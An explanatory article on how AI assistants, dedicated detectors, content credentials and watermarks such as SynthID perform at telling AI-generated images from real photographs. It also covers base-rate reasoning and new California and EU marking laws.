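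Some of this was random variation. When the researchers repeated an identical request 15 days later, gpt-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers, nearly as many as the 11.4% it changed when the examples were different. For claude-sonnet-4.6 the figures were 1.5% and 6.8%, so the examples caused most of its changes. People don't normally give an assistant labelled examples, but they also rarely ask the same question twice, so they usually won't find out that a second try might have produced the opposite answer.

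The models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in July than in June. Most of the June models were overconfident, and Llama-4-maverick's average confidence was 29 points higher than its accuracy. For gpt-5.6-sol the gap was 0.1 points, and claude-fable-5 was slightly underconfident. But gpt-5.6-sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong (roughly 94% versus 85%), and few readers would take "85% sure" as a warning.

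### Beyond portraits

The test used only portraits and gave real and AI images equal weight. The AI versions came from two generators from July 2025. They have been online since August 2025, and the photographs for longer. If a model was trained on some of these images, its score is too high.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images that had already circulated online. The team traced 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images through news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Gpt-5.6-sol identified 40.5% of the fakes and wrongly labelled 1.7% of the genuine photographs as fake. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about +1.2, so the model was worse at telling fakes from photographs than it had been with portraits, and much more biased towards answering "real". The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash,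 reached 79.2% balanced accuracy but missed 40% of the fakes. Yu and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples and turned their reasoning down or off where possible, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

Text-heavy images had a similar effect on another model. *TextFake* (2026), a test that included real screenshots and documents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified 99.0% of the real images but only 50.9% of the fakes.

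| Model | Images | Fakes caught | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 87.1% | 1.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | Circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 90.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text-heavy images (*TextFake*) | 50.9% | 1.0% |

A model's bias therefore varies with the kind of image, so a developer can't measure it once and correct for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly biased towards answering "AI" on portraits, and correcting for that would have made it miss even more of the text-heavy fakes.

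Results also depend on the generator. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixed real photographs with images from 22 generators, some of them old. Gemini 3 Pro judged 84.0% of the images correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 82.0% and GPT-5.2 63.6%, while many of the smaller open models did no better than guessing. The best of five human experts judged 68.2% correctly.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) breaks results down by generator and finds a much wider spread. The study used 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged parcels, spoiled food and receipts, and had six generators each make a version of every photograph. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B never called a real photograph synthetic. On average they caught 97.6% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 5.9% of those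 from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Gemini 3 Pro, which did so well in the mixed test, caught 7% of the images from Google's own generator.

In this test, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it chose 5 on a seven-point scale and 29% of the time when it chose 7. This is partly because six out of seven images were synthetic, so a model that confidently accepts most images as real will usually be wrong when it is confident. The models could also answer "unsure" but did so only nine times in 5,600.

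These models could distinguish synthetic images from real ones better than their verdicts suggest. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence into a single score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image as more suspicious than a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. As with claude-fable-5, much of the error came from a poorly placed threshold for calling an image synthetic, but Gemini 3 Flash's was too high, so it accepted too many synthetic images as real.

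Asking a second assistant may not help much. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. If their mistakes had been independent, the share missed by all four would have been only about 10%.

### Captions and small edits

Models sometimes seem to detect a fake visually when they are reading text on or around the picture. Of the fake images that Yu and colleagues collected, 126 included part of the surrounding post, such as a caption or a watermark. Gpt-5.6-sol caught 61.9% of these with the surroundings and 34.1% after the researchers cropped them out. It rejected a fake picture of a train because of a Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. The chatbots in NewsGuard's test also relied on the Sora logo.

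Small edits are even harder to detect because nearly everything in the picture is genuine. Yu and colleagues tested models on 20 edited photographs and their originals. Gemini-3.8-Flash accepted the original and rejected the edit in eight of the 20 pairs, and gpt-5.6-sol did so in one. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted the edited version as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems in the study judged both versions correctly.

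### Reasons that follow the verdict

A reason such as "the skin is too smooth" sounds like something a user could check. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 of the models' reasons and had an AI model sort them by the cues they mentioned. Excessive smoothness was the most common cue, appearing in 49% of the reasons.

Answers that mentioned smoothness were 24.4 percentage points more accurate than average on AI images, but 77.6 points less accurate on real photographs. Models mostly mention smoothness when they have answered "AI", which is correct for an AI image and wrong for a photograph. Answers that used words such as "natural" and "realistic" were 17.1 points more accurate on real photographs and 73 points less accurate on AI images.

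The cues carried some information. Among answers of "AI", those that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that did not. Among answers of "real", those that mentioned skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. A concrete detail is therefore a little better as evidence than a general impression, but users shouldn't treat it as independent support for the verdict, because it may describe the answer rather than explain how the model reached it.

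Stock phrases are an even weaker guide. When GPT-5.1 called an image real in the legal-evidence test, 96% of its reasons were phrases like "no AI artifacts visible" that named nothing specific to the picture. The share was 79% for Qwen3-VL, 45% for each Gemini model, and 14% for people. The two models that used these phrases most were also the least accurate. Such a phrase means only that the model found no flaw, which is also what one would expect if the image were a good fake.

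The models in the portrait test almost never expressed uncertainty in their reasons, whereas 49.1% of people said they had relied on a feeling. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people ticked items on a list while the models wrote one short sentence and gave their confidence separately. Use of the "unsure" option is better evidence. The models chose it for nine of 5,600 answers, while the people tested by Tan and colleagues chose it for 5.4% of theirs.

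### How well people do

People's scores vary as much as the models' do. Adults averaged 85% in the portrait test and 64.8% in the legal-evidence test. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, although the pictures, like those in the portrait test, were of men and women.

The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between the two tests that used pictures of people. Kim and colleagues had each generator recreate a given face. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney and kept the most realistic result. A careful faker can do the same, so his images may be closer to what such a person would post. His results are a weaker guide to AI images in general, most of which nobody has selected for realism.

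In the legal-evidence test, people called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic and 34.6% of the synthetic ones real. Receipts caused the most false alarms, with people calling 51.3% of the real ones synthetic. They often pointed to creases, warping and uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. They were already looking for odd lettering, so advice to look for it would not have helped.

The evidence is mixed on whether looking for longer helps. Pavão found that slower answers were more accurate, but his participants took only about seven seconds per image on average. In the legal-evidence test, accuracy fell from 72.0% among the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, to 60.6% among the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. A few more seconds may help someone who is rushing, but people who look for much longer are probably doing so because the picture is hard.

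People sometimes have an advantage over models because they ask whether a scene makes sense. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models classified it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7, and GPT-5.1's response described its textures and lighting as natural.

### Dedicated detectors

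Dedicated detectors are programs that only separate real images from generated ones. Many look for statistical traces too faint for a person to see. For example, generators often enlarge an image as they build it, which can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a detector that filters an image to bring out its fine texture, the difference between each pixel and its neighbours, and the differences between the red, green and blue channels. It also uses a Fourier transform to break the image into coarse and fine repeating patterns, and measures their strength and alignment. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which combinations of these measurements point to a generated image.

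Other detectors start with an image encoder, a general-purpose network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Newer encoders separate generated images from real ones far better than older encoders do. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) scored images by whether an encoder placed them closer to a description of a generated image or of a real one. With CLIP, an older encoder, the average generated image scored only 0.3 standard deviations above the average real one. With two newer encoders, the gaps were 2.1 and 2.4 standard deviations. The newer encoders may do better because their training data included more generated images.

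Most detectors learn the traces left by particular generators, and new generators leave different ones. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50%, the result of guessing, and three missed at least 99.8% of the generated images. Retraining on a small sample from the same generators raised a detector called AIDE from 49.7% to 87.1%, and the researchers' own detector reached 88.5%. But on two other collections of images, AIDE fell to 52.3% and 64.1%, and the researchers' detector fell to 69.8% and 68.3%.

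*SciFigDetect* (2026) found the same weakness in detectors of scientific figures. Those trained on one generator's figures often failed on another's. The best detector averaged 95.6% after training on both, but that is weak evidence of how well it would do on a third generator's figures.

Sharing an image can also remove the traces. JPEG compression discards fine detail that many detectors rely on, and shrinking or blurring a picture removes more. In tests by Ding and colleagues, all of these changes made nearly every detector perform worse. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut their own detector's accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a blur of two pixels left it close to chance.

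Compression can also distort a detector's training. If the real photographs in the training set are JPEGs that have passed through many websites and the AI images come straight from the generator, a detector can score well by recognising compression. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports this problem in one of its own test collections. A detector trained this way might accept an AI image as real because somebody had saved it as a JPEG.

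These weaknesses combine in images that have circulated online. One detector that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight older test sets but only 60.6% on their circulating images. On those images, the ten detectors of this type averaged 58.0%, while the eight general-purpose models averaged 73.1%. In the legal-evidence test, three older detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the synthetic images.

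General-purpose models can use knowledge that a detector of pixel traces doesn't have. Yu and colleagues showed several of them a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 identified it as fake using the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire, as well as irregularities in the letters and flames. Gpt-5.6-sol classified it as real because the lighting and terrain looked consistent with a real fire.

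## What can content credentials and watermarks establish?

A model or detector that examines an image's pixels has to infer where the image came from. Content Credentials and watermarks, by contrast, are signals that a camera, editing program or AI generator adds on purpose and a matching checker looks for later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its watermark, argues that such signals can also establish more than a detector can. A detector might establish that AI made a picture, but it usually can't tell which company's AI it was. However, a checker can only find these signals if someone added them.

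### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the cross-industry group that writes the standard for Content Credentials. Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a protest with a camera that supports it. The camera creates a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. C2PA describes the process in its explainer:

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when and where the camera took it and whether AI played any part.
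2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data, and stores it in the manifest. Even a tiny change to the picture would give a different hash, and in practice nobody could find a second picture with the same one.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. It attaches the manifest to the file, usually by embedding it.

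The hash ties the credential to one picture, so a forger can't simply copy a manifest from a genuine photograph to a fake. The signature protects the statements in the manifest, so the check would fail if somebody changed the date after the camera signed it.

A signature is of little use if nobody knows whose key made it. The signer therefore supplies a certificate, of the type secure websites use, that links the key to a named organisation. The checker looks for that organisation on a list of trusted signers. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases every decision about trust on the signer's identity. It also provides for trusted time-stamps, which let a checker confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the camera used it.

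The signer is normally the maker of the device or software, not the person using it. C2PA leaves people's identities out of the core standard to protect privacy, although extensions can add them. The photojournalist's credential might therefore identify her camera's manufacturer but not her.

Now suppose she crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the camera's manifest, then writes a new one with a list of the edits and a hash of the edited picture. It keeps the camera's manifest as the record of an "ingredient". A picture assembled from several others has several ingredients, each with its own history, so the record can branch.

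A later checker can't test the whole tree in the same way. The file usually contains the edited picture but not the original, so the checker has nothing to compare with the original's hash. It has to rely on the editing program, which recorded whether the camera's credential was valid when it imported the picture. Trusting the edit history therefore means trusting each program that signed a part of it.

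C2PA's implementation guidance recommends an "update manifest" when somebody adds or redacts an assertion in the record without changing the picture. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that receives signed footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it.

The history can also have gaps. If the photojournalist's editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Google Cloud classes any such change as tampering, even if the editor only trimmed the photo to fit a page. A failed check is a reason to look for the original, but it isn't evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Another program can later sign the cropped version, and C2PA treats that signer as vouching for the crop too.

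### What a valid credential leaves open

A successful check confirms that the manifest is well formed, that it belongs to this file, and that neither has changed since signing. It also shows whether the signer is on the trusted list. The result concerns who signed which statements about the file. C2PA says that provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

An AI-generated image can pass every part of a content credential check. When someone makes a picture of a flood with one of Google's image models, Google signs a credential recording that AI generated it. Google Cloud says such an image counts as "authentic" when its credential is valid, because the file has the origin that the record describes. An assistant that repeated that word to someone asking "is this real?" would give nearly the opposite of the right impression. The useful part of the credential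 for that person is the statement that AI made the picture.

A camera's credential can mislead in other ways. Its signature would be just as valid on a photograph of a staged scene or of an AI image on a large screen. A camera set to the wrong date would sign the wrong date. Google Cloud does not promise that a credential's assertions are true and leaves people to decide whether they trust the source.

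Credentials could still help with false captions. If the person who filmed the Glasgow fire had used a phone that signed the time and place, the record would have contradicted the claim that the clip came from Tel Aviv. But the copy on X would have needed to keep that record, and copies often lose it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it.

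C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is to keep a second copy online. A checker can find that copy using a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. C2PA calls this a durable credential. It works only if the company keeps the copy and the checker looks for it.

### A signal in the pixels

Metadata is stored alongside the pixels in a file. A screenshot creates a new file from what is on the screen, so it copies the pixels but not the metadata. An invisible watermark is a pattern of very small changes to the pixels themselves, so a screenshot copies it too.

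Google's SynthID for images uses two neural networks. An encoder adds a pattern to a picture after a generator has finished it, and a decoder later scores how likely a picture is to contain that pattern. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for all its image generators.

Gowal and colleagues express the training goal as a formula. Let x be a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random change such as a crop or compression. The aim is to choose f and g so as to

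minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The function ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the watermark in a marked picture after the change, and the second penalises it for finding a watermark in an unmarked picture. The final condition limits d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, to a small amount ε.

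The random change τ makes the watermark survive ordinary handling, because during training the encoder is rewarded only for patterns that the decoder can still find in altered copies. A stronger pattern would survive more alterations, but people might see it. The developers therefore put marked and unmarked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked ones. They wanted their picks to be only about as accurate as guessing.

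For a public test, Gowal and colleagues used SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 ways, including rotation, compression, noise, photo filters and overlaid text. They set the decoder's threshold so that it would wrongly find a watermark in about 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| Changes applied | Watermarks found by SynthID-O | Best of seven rivals |
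|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combined changes, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google was testing its own product, and it chose the changes and how strong they could be. It left out changes that would visibly ruin a picture, so the results may not hold for an image that people have screenshotted, cropped and compressed a dozen times. Even so, the watermark is much more durable than metadata, because a single screenshot is enough to remove an embedded credential.

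The watermark can also carry a message, which is 136 bits long in SynthID-O. Gowal and colleagues say a provider can use this message to tell apart the companies that share the system. This is probably how OpenAI can put SynthID in its images without Gemini identifying them as Google's. But 136 bits is enough for only 17 characters of ordinary text, so a watermark can't hold an edit history as a credential can.

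### Deciding when the watermark is there

The decoder produces a score, which someone has to turn into an answer. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that measures how unusual a new picture's score would be in each of two reference sets, one of marked pictures and one of unmarked pictures.

Suppose the new picture scores higher than all 999 unmarked reference pictures. The method counts the reference pictures that score at least as high, which is zero here, then adds one and divides by 1,000 to get 0.1%. An unmarked picture would very rarely score this high, so the system can report a watermark. If the score is instead unusually low for a marked picture, the system can report no watermark.

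When a score is too ambiguous for either answer, the system can abstain. This lets its developers limit both false alarms and missed watermarks, but it leaves some users without an answer. The Gemini app, for example, sometimes replies that it isn't clear whether Google's AI made or edited an item. Google says this is commonly because the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or because the AI edit was too small.

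An attacker can sometimes remove a watermark or credential, or forge a watermark on a picture that shouldn't have one.

### Checking a file with Gemini

Google added the SynthID check to the Gemini app on 20 November 2025, at first for images only. Gemini looks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). The reply can therefore mix a reliable measurement with the kind of visual guess that models often get wrong, so a statement about SynthID deserves much more trust than one about natural-looking shadows in the same reply.

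The app accepts one file at a time, up to 100 MB. Videos must be shorter than 90 seconds and audio files shorter than an hour. A user gets about ten checks of each kind in 24 hours, which is enough for an occasional doubtful post but not for a newsroom covering a war. Google also advises people to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload collages. Many people have a screenshot of a whole post, including the caption and buttons, which is poorly suited to the test.

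Gemini identifies the parts of a video in which it found a watermark, but the watermark may not run through the whole of each part. A news report that includes three seconds of AI footage could therefore produce a positive result even if the rest is genuine.

Gemini's check for Content Credentials also has gaps. It accepts only credentials that use version 2.2 or later of the format and come from products on C2PA's conforming list. It doesn't look up credentials stored online, so it can't use durable credentials if the embedded copy is gone. Google says the app may call a credential invalid because somebody altered the file, the format is too old, or the program that wrote it had a bug. Only the first reason concerns the picture itself, and the alteration may have been a harmless crop.

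### Checking a file with OpenAI's tool

OpenAI previewed a public checker on 19 May 2026, the same day it announced SynthID for its images. The tool first accepted images, and on 31 July OpenAI added audio and a developer interface that lets other companies build the check into their own products. By December OpenAI also listed PDFs as supported.

The tool looks for a Content Credential that OpenAI signed and for an OpenAI SynthID watermark. Supported images carry both, while audio carries only the watermark. OpenAI says that a detected signal means its tools generated or exported the file, so the signals can also appear in an edited photograph of a real event. For example, someone might upload a genuine wedding photograph to ChatGPT, ask it to remove a stranger from the background, and download a file with OpenAI's signals in it.

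If the tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion. It says its own content may have no signal because the content predates the signals, it came from an unsupported product, a website stripped the metadata, later changes damaged the watermark, or an audio clip was too short.

Taken together, the checks can give these results:

| Result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential from a trusted signer | The named company's device or software signed these statements, and the file hasn't changed since | Whether the statements and the caption are true |
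| Intact credential from an unknown signer | The file hasn't changed since somebody signed it | Who signed it, and whether to believe them |
| Invalid credential | The file and record don't match, or the checker can't accept the record | Whether anyone meant to deceive |
| No credential | The checker found no record it could read | Nearly everything |
| Gemini finds SynthID | Google's AI very probably made or edited at least part of the item | How much is AI-made, and whether the event happened |
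| Gemini is unsure about SynthID | The evidence fits neither answer well enough | Whether Google's AI was involved |
| Gemini finds no SynthID | Google's AI is an unlikely source, if the item is detailed and not heavily altered | Whether another company's AI made it |
| OpenAI's tool finds a signal | OpenAI's tools very probably generated or exported the file | Accuracy, context, and who made it |
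| OpenAI's tool finds no signal | The tool found no supported OpenAI signal | Whether OpenAI's or anyone else's AI made it |

No result in the table establishes that an image is a real photograph of what its caption describes. A credential from a trusted camera comes closest, because it is positive evidence that a camera took the picture, and it may include a time and place to compare with the caption.

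### Why a missing signal tells people so little

A detected watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, because watermarks almost never turn up by accident. A missing watermark is stronger evidence against AI generation when more AI images carry one. Let a be the share of AI images with a surviving watermark that the checker can read, and let f be the share of other images in which it falsely detects one. Finding a watermark multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by a/f, and finding none multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − f).

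Suppose half of the images people check are AI-generated, half are camera photographs with no AI editing, and f is 0.1%, the rate in Google's test.

| AI images with a readable watermark (a) | Chance of AI if the checker finds one | Chance of AI if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 49% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 41% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5% |

The middle column hardly changes, while the last column ranges from almost no information to fairly good evidence. When *a* is 30%, an image that started with even odds of being AI-generated would still have a 41% chance of being so after a check found no watermark. If fewer than half of the images were AI-generated, all these chances would be lower, but a missing watermark would still shift the odds by the same factor.

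The value of a depends on how many AI images come from generators that add a watermark, how many of those watermarks the checker recognises, and how many survive. If 60% of AI images had a watermark, the checker recognised half of those, and 99.7% survived, a would be about 30%. Making the watermark tougher would then barely raise a, but a checker that recognised every company's watermarks would raise it to about 60%. In NewsGuard's tests, Gemini did well on Google's own images and poorly on Sora videos without a logo, as one would expect from a checker that covers one company.

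People who want to deceive can also pick a generator that leaves no signal. The value of *a* is therefore probably lower among the fakes that cause trouble than among AI images in general, most of which aren't meant to pass as photographs.

Google and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, mark a great deal of material, but nobody knows what share of all AI images has a mark because nobody has a count of the unmarked ones. Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and a month later Kohli and Richardson gave a total of over 20 billion pieces of content. Google Cloud lists 21 versions of its image, video and music models that sign their output with Content Credentials. OpenAI has attached credentials to images since 2024 but began adding SynthID watermarks only in May 2026.

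Less evidence is available for cameras and platforms. OpenAI says camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the C2PA standard but gives no numbers. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then explains that credentials are optional and that nobody should judge an item purely by whether it has one. The explanation is a better guide than the "Maybe", because most reasons for a missing credential, such as an older phone or a screenshot, apply to genuine pictures as much as to fakes.

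### Google's claim about a missing watermark

Google makes a stronger claim than OpenAI. On its help page for the Gemini check, Google says that if the app detects no SynthID, the item "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". It also says there that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that a small AI edit might not carry a detectable one. These statements can't all be strictly true, because an item with no detectable watermark may still have been created or edited by Google AI.

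The claim is closer to the truth than the contradiction suggests, because it concerns only Google's AI. Google says it watermarks all the images its AI generates, so the reliability of a clean result depends mostly on whether the watermark survives. If SynthID in the app survives as well as SynthID-O did in the test, only about one watermarked image in 350 would lose its mark even under the strongest single settings. For a detailed picture that hasn't been altered much, a clean result is good evidence that Google's AI didn't make it.

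A missing SynthID watermark is weaker evidence that Google's AI wasn't involved if the image is nearly blank, has only a small edit, or has been shared many times. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can choose not to watermark images that are almost uniform in colour. Images that Google's models made before SynthID arrived in August 2023 would also lack a watermark.

Gemini followed Google's rule when it told The Intercept that SynthID ruled out the use of Google's AI in the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. That overstated the evidence, because a missing watermark can only make Google's involvement less likely. OpenAI's refusal to draw a conclusion is more accurate. OpenAI also has more reason for caution, because its images from before May 2026 had only metadata, which a single upload can remove. A great many of those images must now be circulating with no signal.

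### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have begun to require companies to mark AI-generated media. These laws could increase the share of AI images that carry a readable signal. Some requirements took effect only days ago, and others have not yet taken effect.

| Date | Law | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California | Makers of AI generators with over a million monthly users | Offer a free checking tool and put hidden marks in images, video and audio |
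| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of generators that go on the market from this date | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| 30 September 2026 | California | Makers of all generators open to the public in the state | Follow a revised version of the August duties |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of generators already on the market before August | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Look for standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |
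| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Put a hidden record in content from new devices by default |

#### California

The California AI Transparency Act originally required companies to provide an "AI detection tool", but the tool only had to recognise media from the company's own generator, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Senate Bill 1000, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which took effect at once, renamed it a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool verifies a mark that a company has already added to the media.

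According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers generators of any size that the public can use in California, with some exemptions for video games and assistive technology. The tool must remain free, accept an uploaded file or a web address, and report the provenance data it finds about the system. A company may now meet the duty by using another company's tool. If several companies chose the same one, a person with an unfamiliar picture would have fewer tools to try, but the law doesn't require them to share one.

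The hidden mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. It must now also record whether AI created the content or altered it, which would help with pictures like the one of Levy Armstrong. The company must make the mark permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Changes such as cropping, resizing and colour correction don't count as AI alterations, so a photograph that an AI tool has only brightened needs no mark.

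Senate Bill 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. State Senator Becker, the bill's author, argued that such labels imply that all unlabelled content is authentic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), includes his argument but also sums up California's strategy as labelling all AI content "fake" and a large part of real content "real". Like the question "is this real?", those labels fail to distinguish between origin, editing and context.

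From January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to tell people whether provenance data is available for an item. The services must also name the AI system or camera behind it and, where feasible, stop knowingly stripping the data, which could remove one of the main reasons that credentials go missing. But the problem that Becker described may then return, because people who get used to seeing an AI label may take its absence as a sign of authenticity, especially if the platforms don't explain it.

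Companies that break the Act face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. On the same day, Newsom signed another bill that bans deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio so that a machine can recognise them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the grace period, which ended on 2 December, for generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026. There has therefore been little time to see how well companies comply. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October, citing the Act.

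According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, companies' duty to mark AI output doesn't cover translations, source code or short outputs, among other things. A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires those who publish deepfakes to label them visibly. That rule helps most with material from people who obey it, and someone who passes off a fabricated airport attack as news is unlikely to label it.

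The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The code says that it is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. It asks for marks that are effective, robust and interoperable (able to work with different companies' systems), as far as technology allows. Interoperability would help users most, because they have to try one checker after another when only a mark's maker can read it.

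#### What the laws leave to the companies

California requires companies to offer a checking tool, and the EU requires them to mark their output. Neither rule requires a chatbot to run the available checks when a user uploads a picture and asks whether it is real. A company can comply with California's rule by putting the tool on a separate web page, while its assistant still judges the same picture by how it looks.

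California's rules for cameras and phones will also take years to affect what people see. They apply only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, and people will keep using older phones. Manufacturers have to provide the record only where technically feasible, and they must let users choose whether to include it. A witness who films the police may have good reason to leave it out. For a long time, assistants will receive many genuine pictures from ordinary phones, and many fakes, with no credential or watermark.

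## How sure should an assistant be before it says "real" or "fake"?

When a file carries no credential or watermark, an assistant has to judge it on evidence that is sometimes misleading. How reliable its verdict is depends on how often it calls real items fake or fake items real, and on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the items people ask about.

### How a good detector gives bad verdicts

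In Kim and colleagues' tests on portraits, claude-fable-5 caught 100% of the fakes but called 22.7% of genuine photographs fake, while gpt-5.6-sol caught about 87% of the fakes and called about 1.5% of genuine photographs fake.

Suppose people submit 10,000 pictures, of which 500 (5%) are fake. A catches all 500 but also calls 2,157 of the 9,500 genuine photographs fake, so 19% of its "fake" verdicts are right. B catches 436 of the fakes and calls 143 genuine photographs fake, so 75% of its "fake" verdicts are right.

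Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers more quickly when written in odds:

odds of a fake after the verdict = odds of a fake before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a "fake" verdict is the chance of getting that verdict on a fake divided by the chance of getting it on a genuine item. It is 100 ÷ 22.7, or about 4.4, for A and 87.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 58, for B. If 5% of items are fake, the odds that an item is fake are 1 to 19. A "fake" verdict from A raises those odds to 4.4 to 19, a probability of 19%, and one from B raises them to 58 to 19, a probability of 75%.

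| Share of fakes | A's "fake" is right | B's "fake" is right | B's "real" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 19% | 75% | 0.7% |
| 12% | 38% | 89% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 81% | 98% | 12% |
| 80% | 95% | 99.6% | 34% |

Each judge's error rates are the same in every row, but as fakes become more common, a "fake" verdict is more likely to be right and a "real" verdict is more likely to be wrong. When half the pictures are fake, B's "fake" verdicts are right 98% of the time, but 12% of the pictures it calls real are fake. A missed none of the 132 fakes it saw. At that rate its "real" verdicts would be right in every row, but a test of that size can't rule out a miss rate of 2%.

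The same arithmetic applies to text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are right about 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% of the time if half are.

When fakes are rare, how often a "fake" verdict is right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is small. B's 1.5% comes from one photograph out of 66. Two more mistakes would have cut its accuracy when it says "fake" from 75% to 50%, while another run at the model's highest reasoning setting produced no false alarms. A's false-alarm rate can have averaged at most about 16% in its other runs, and even at that rate its "fake" verdicts would be right only a quarter of the time. Dedicated detectors vary even more. *REALIS* (2026) found false-alarm rates from under 1% to 59% when it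 ran them at their default threshold.

### Why an assistant doesn't know its base rate

*SoK*, a review of deepfake datasets by Layton, Tucker and colleagues, found no study of what share of media on the internet is fake. Even if that figure were known, an assistant couldn't use it as a base rate, because people often ask about things they already doubt. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a WhatsApp tipline for audio and video that people suspect is AI-generated (World Economic Forum, 2024). The share of fakes among its submissions is presumably much higher than on WhatsApp as a whole. An assistant gets suspicious items like these as well as idle questions about ordinary pictures.

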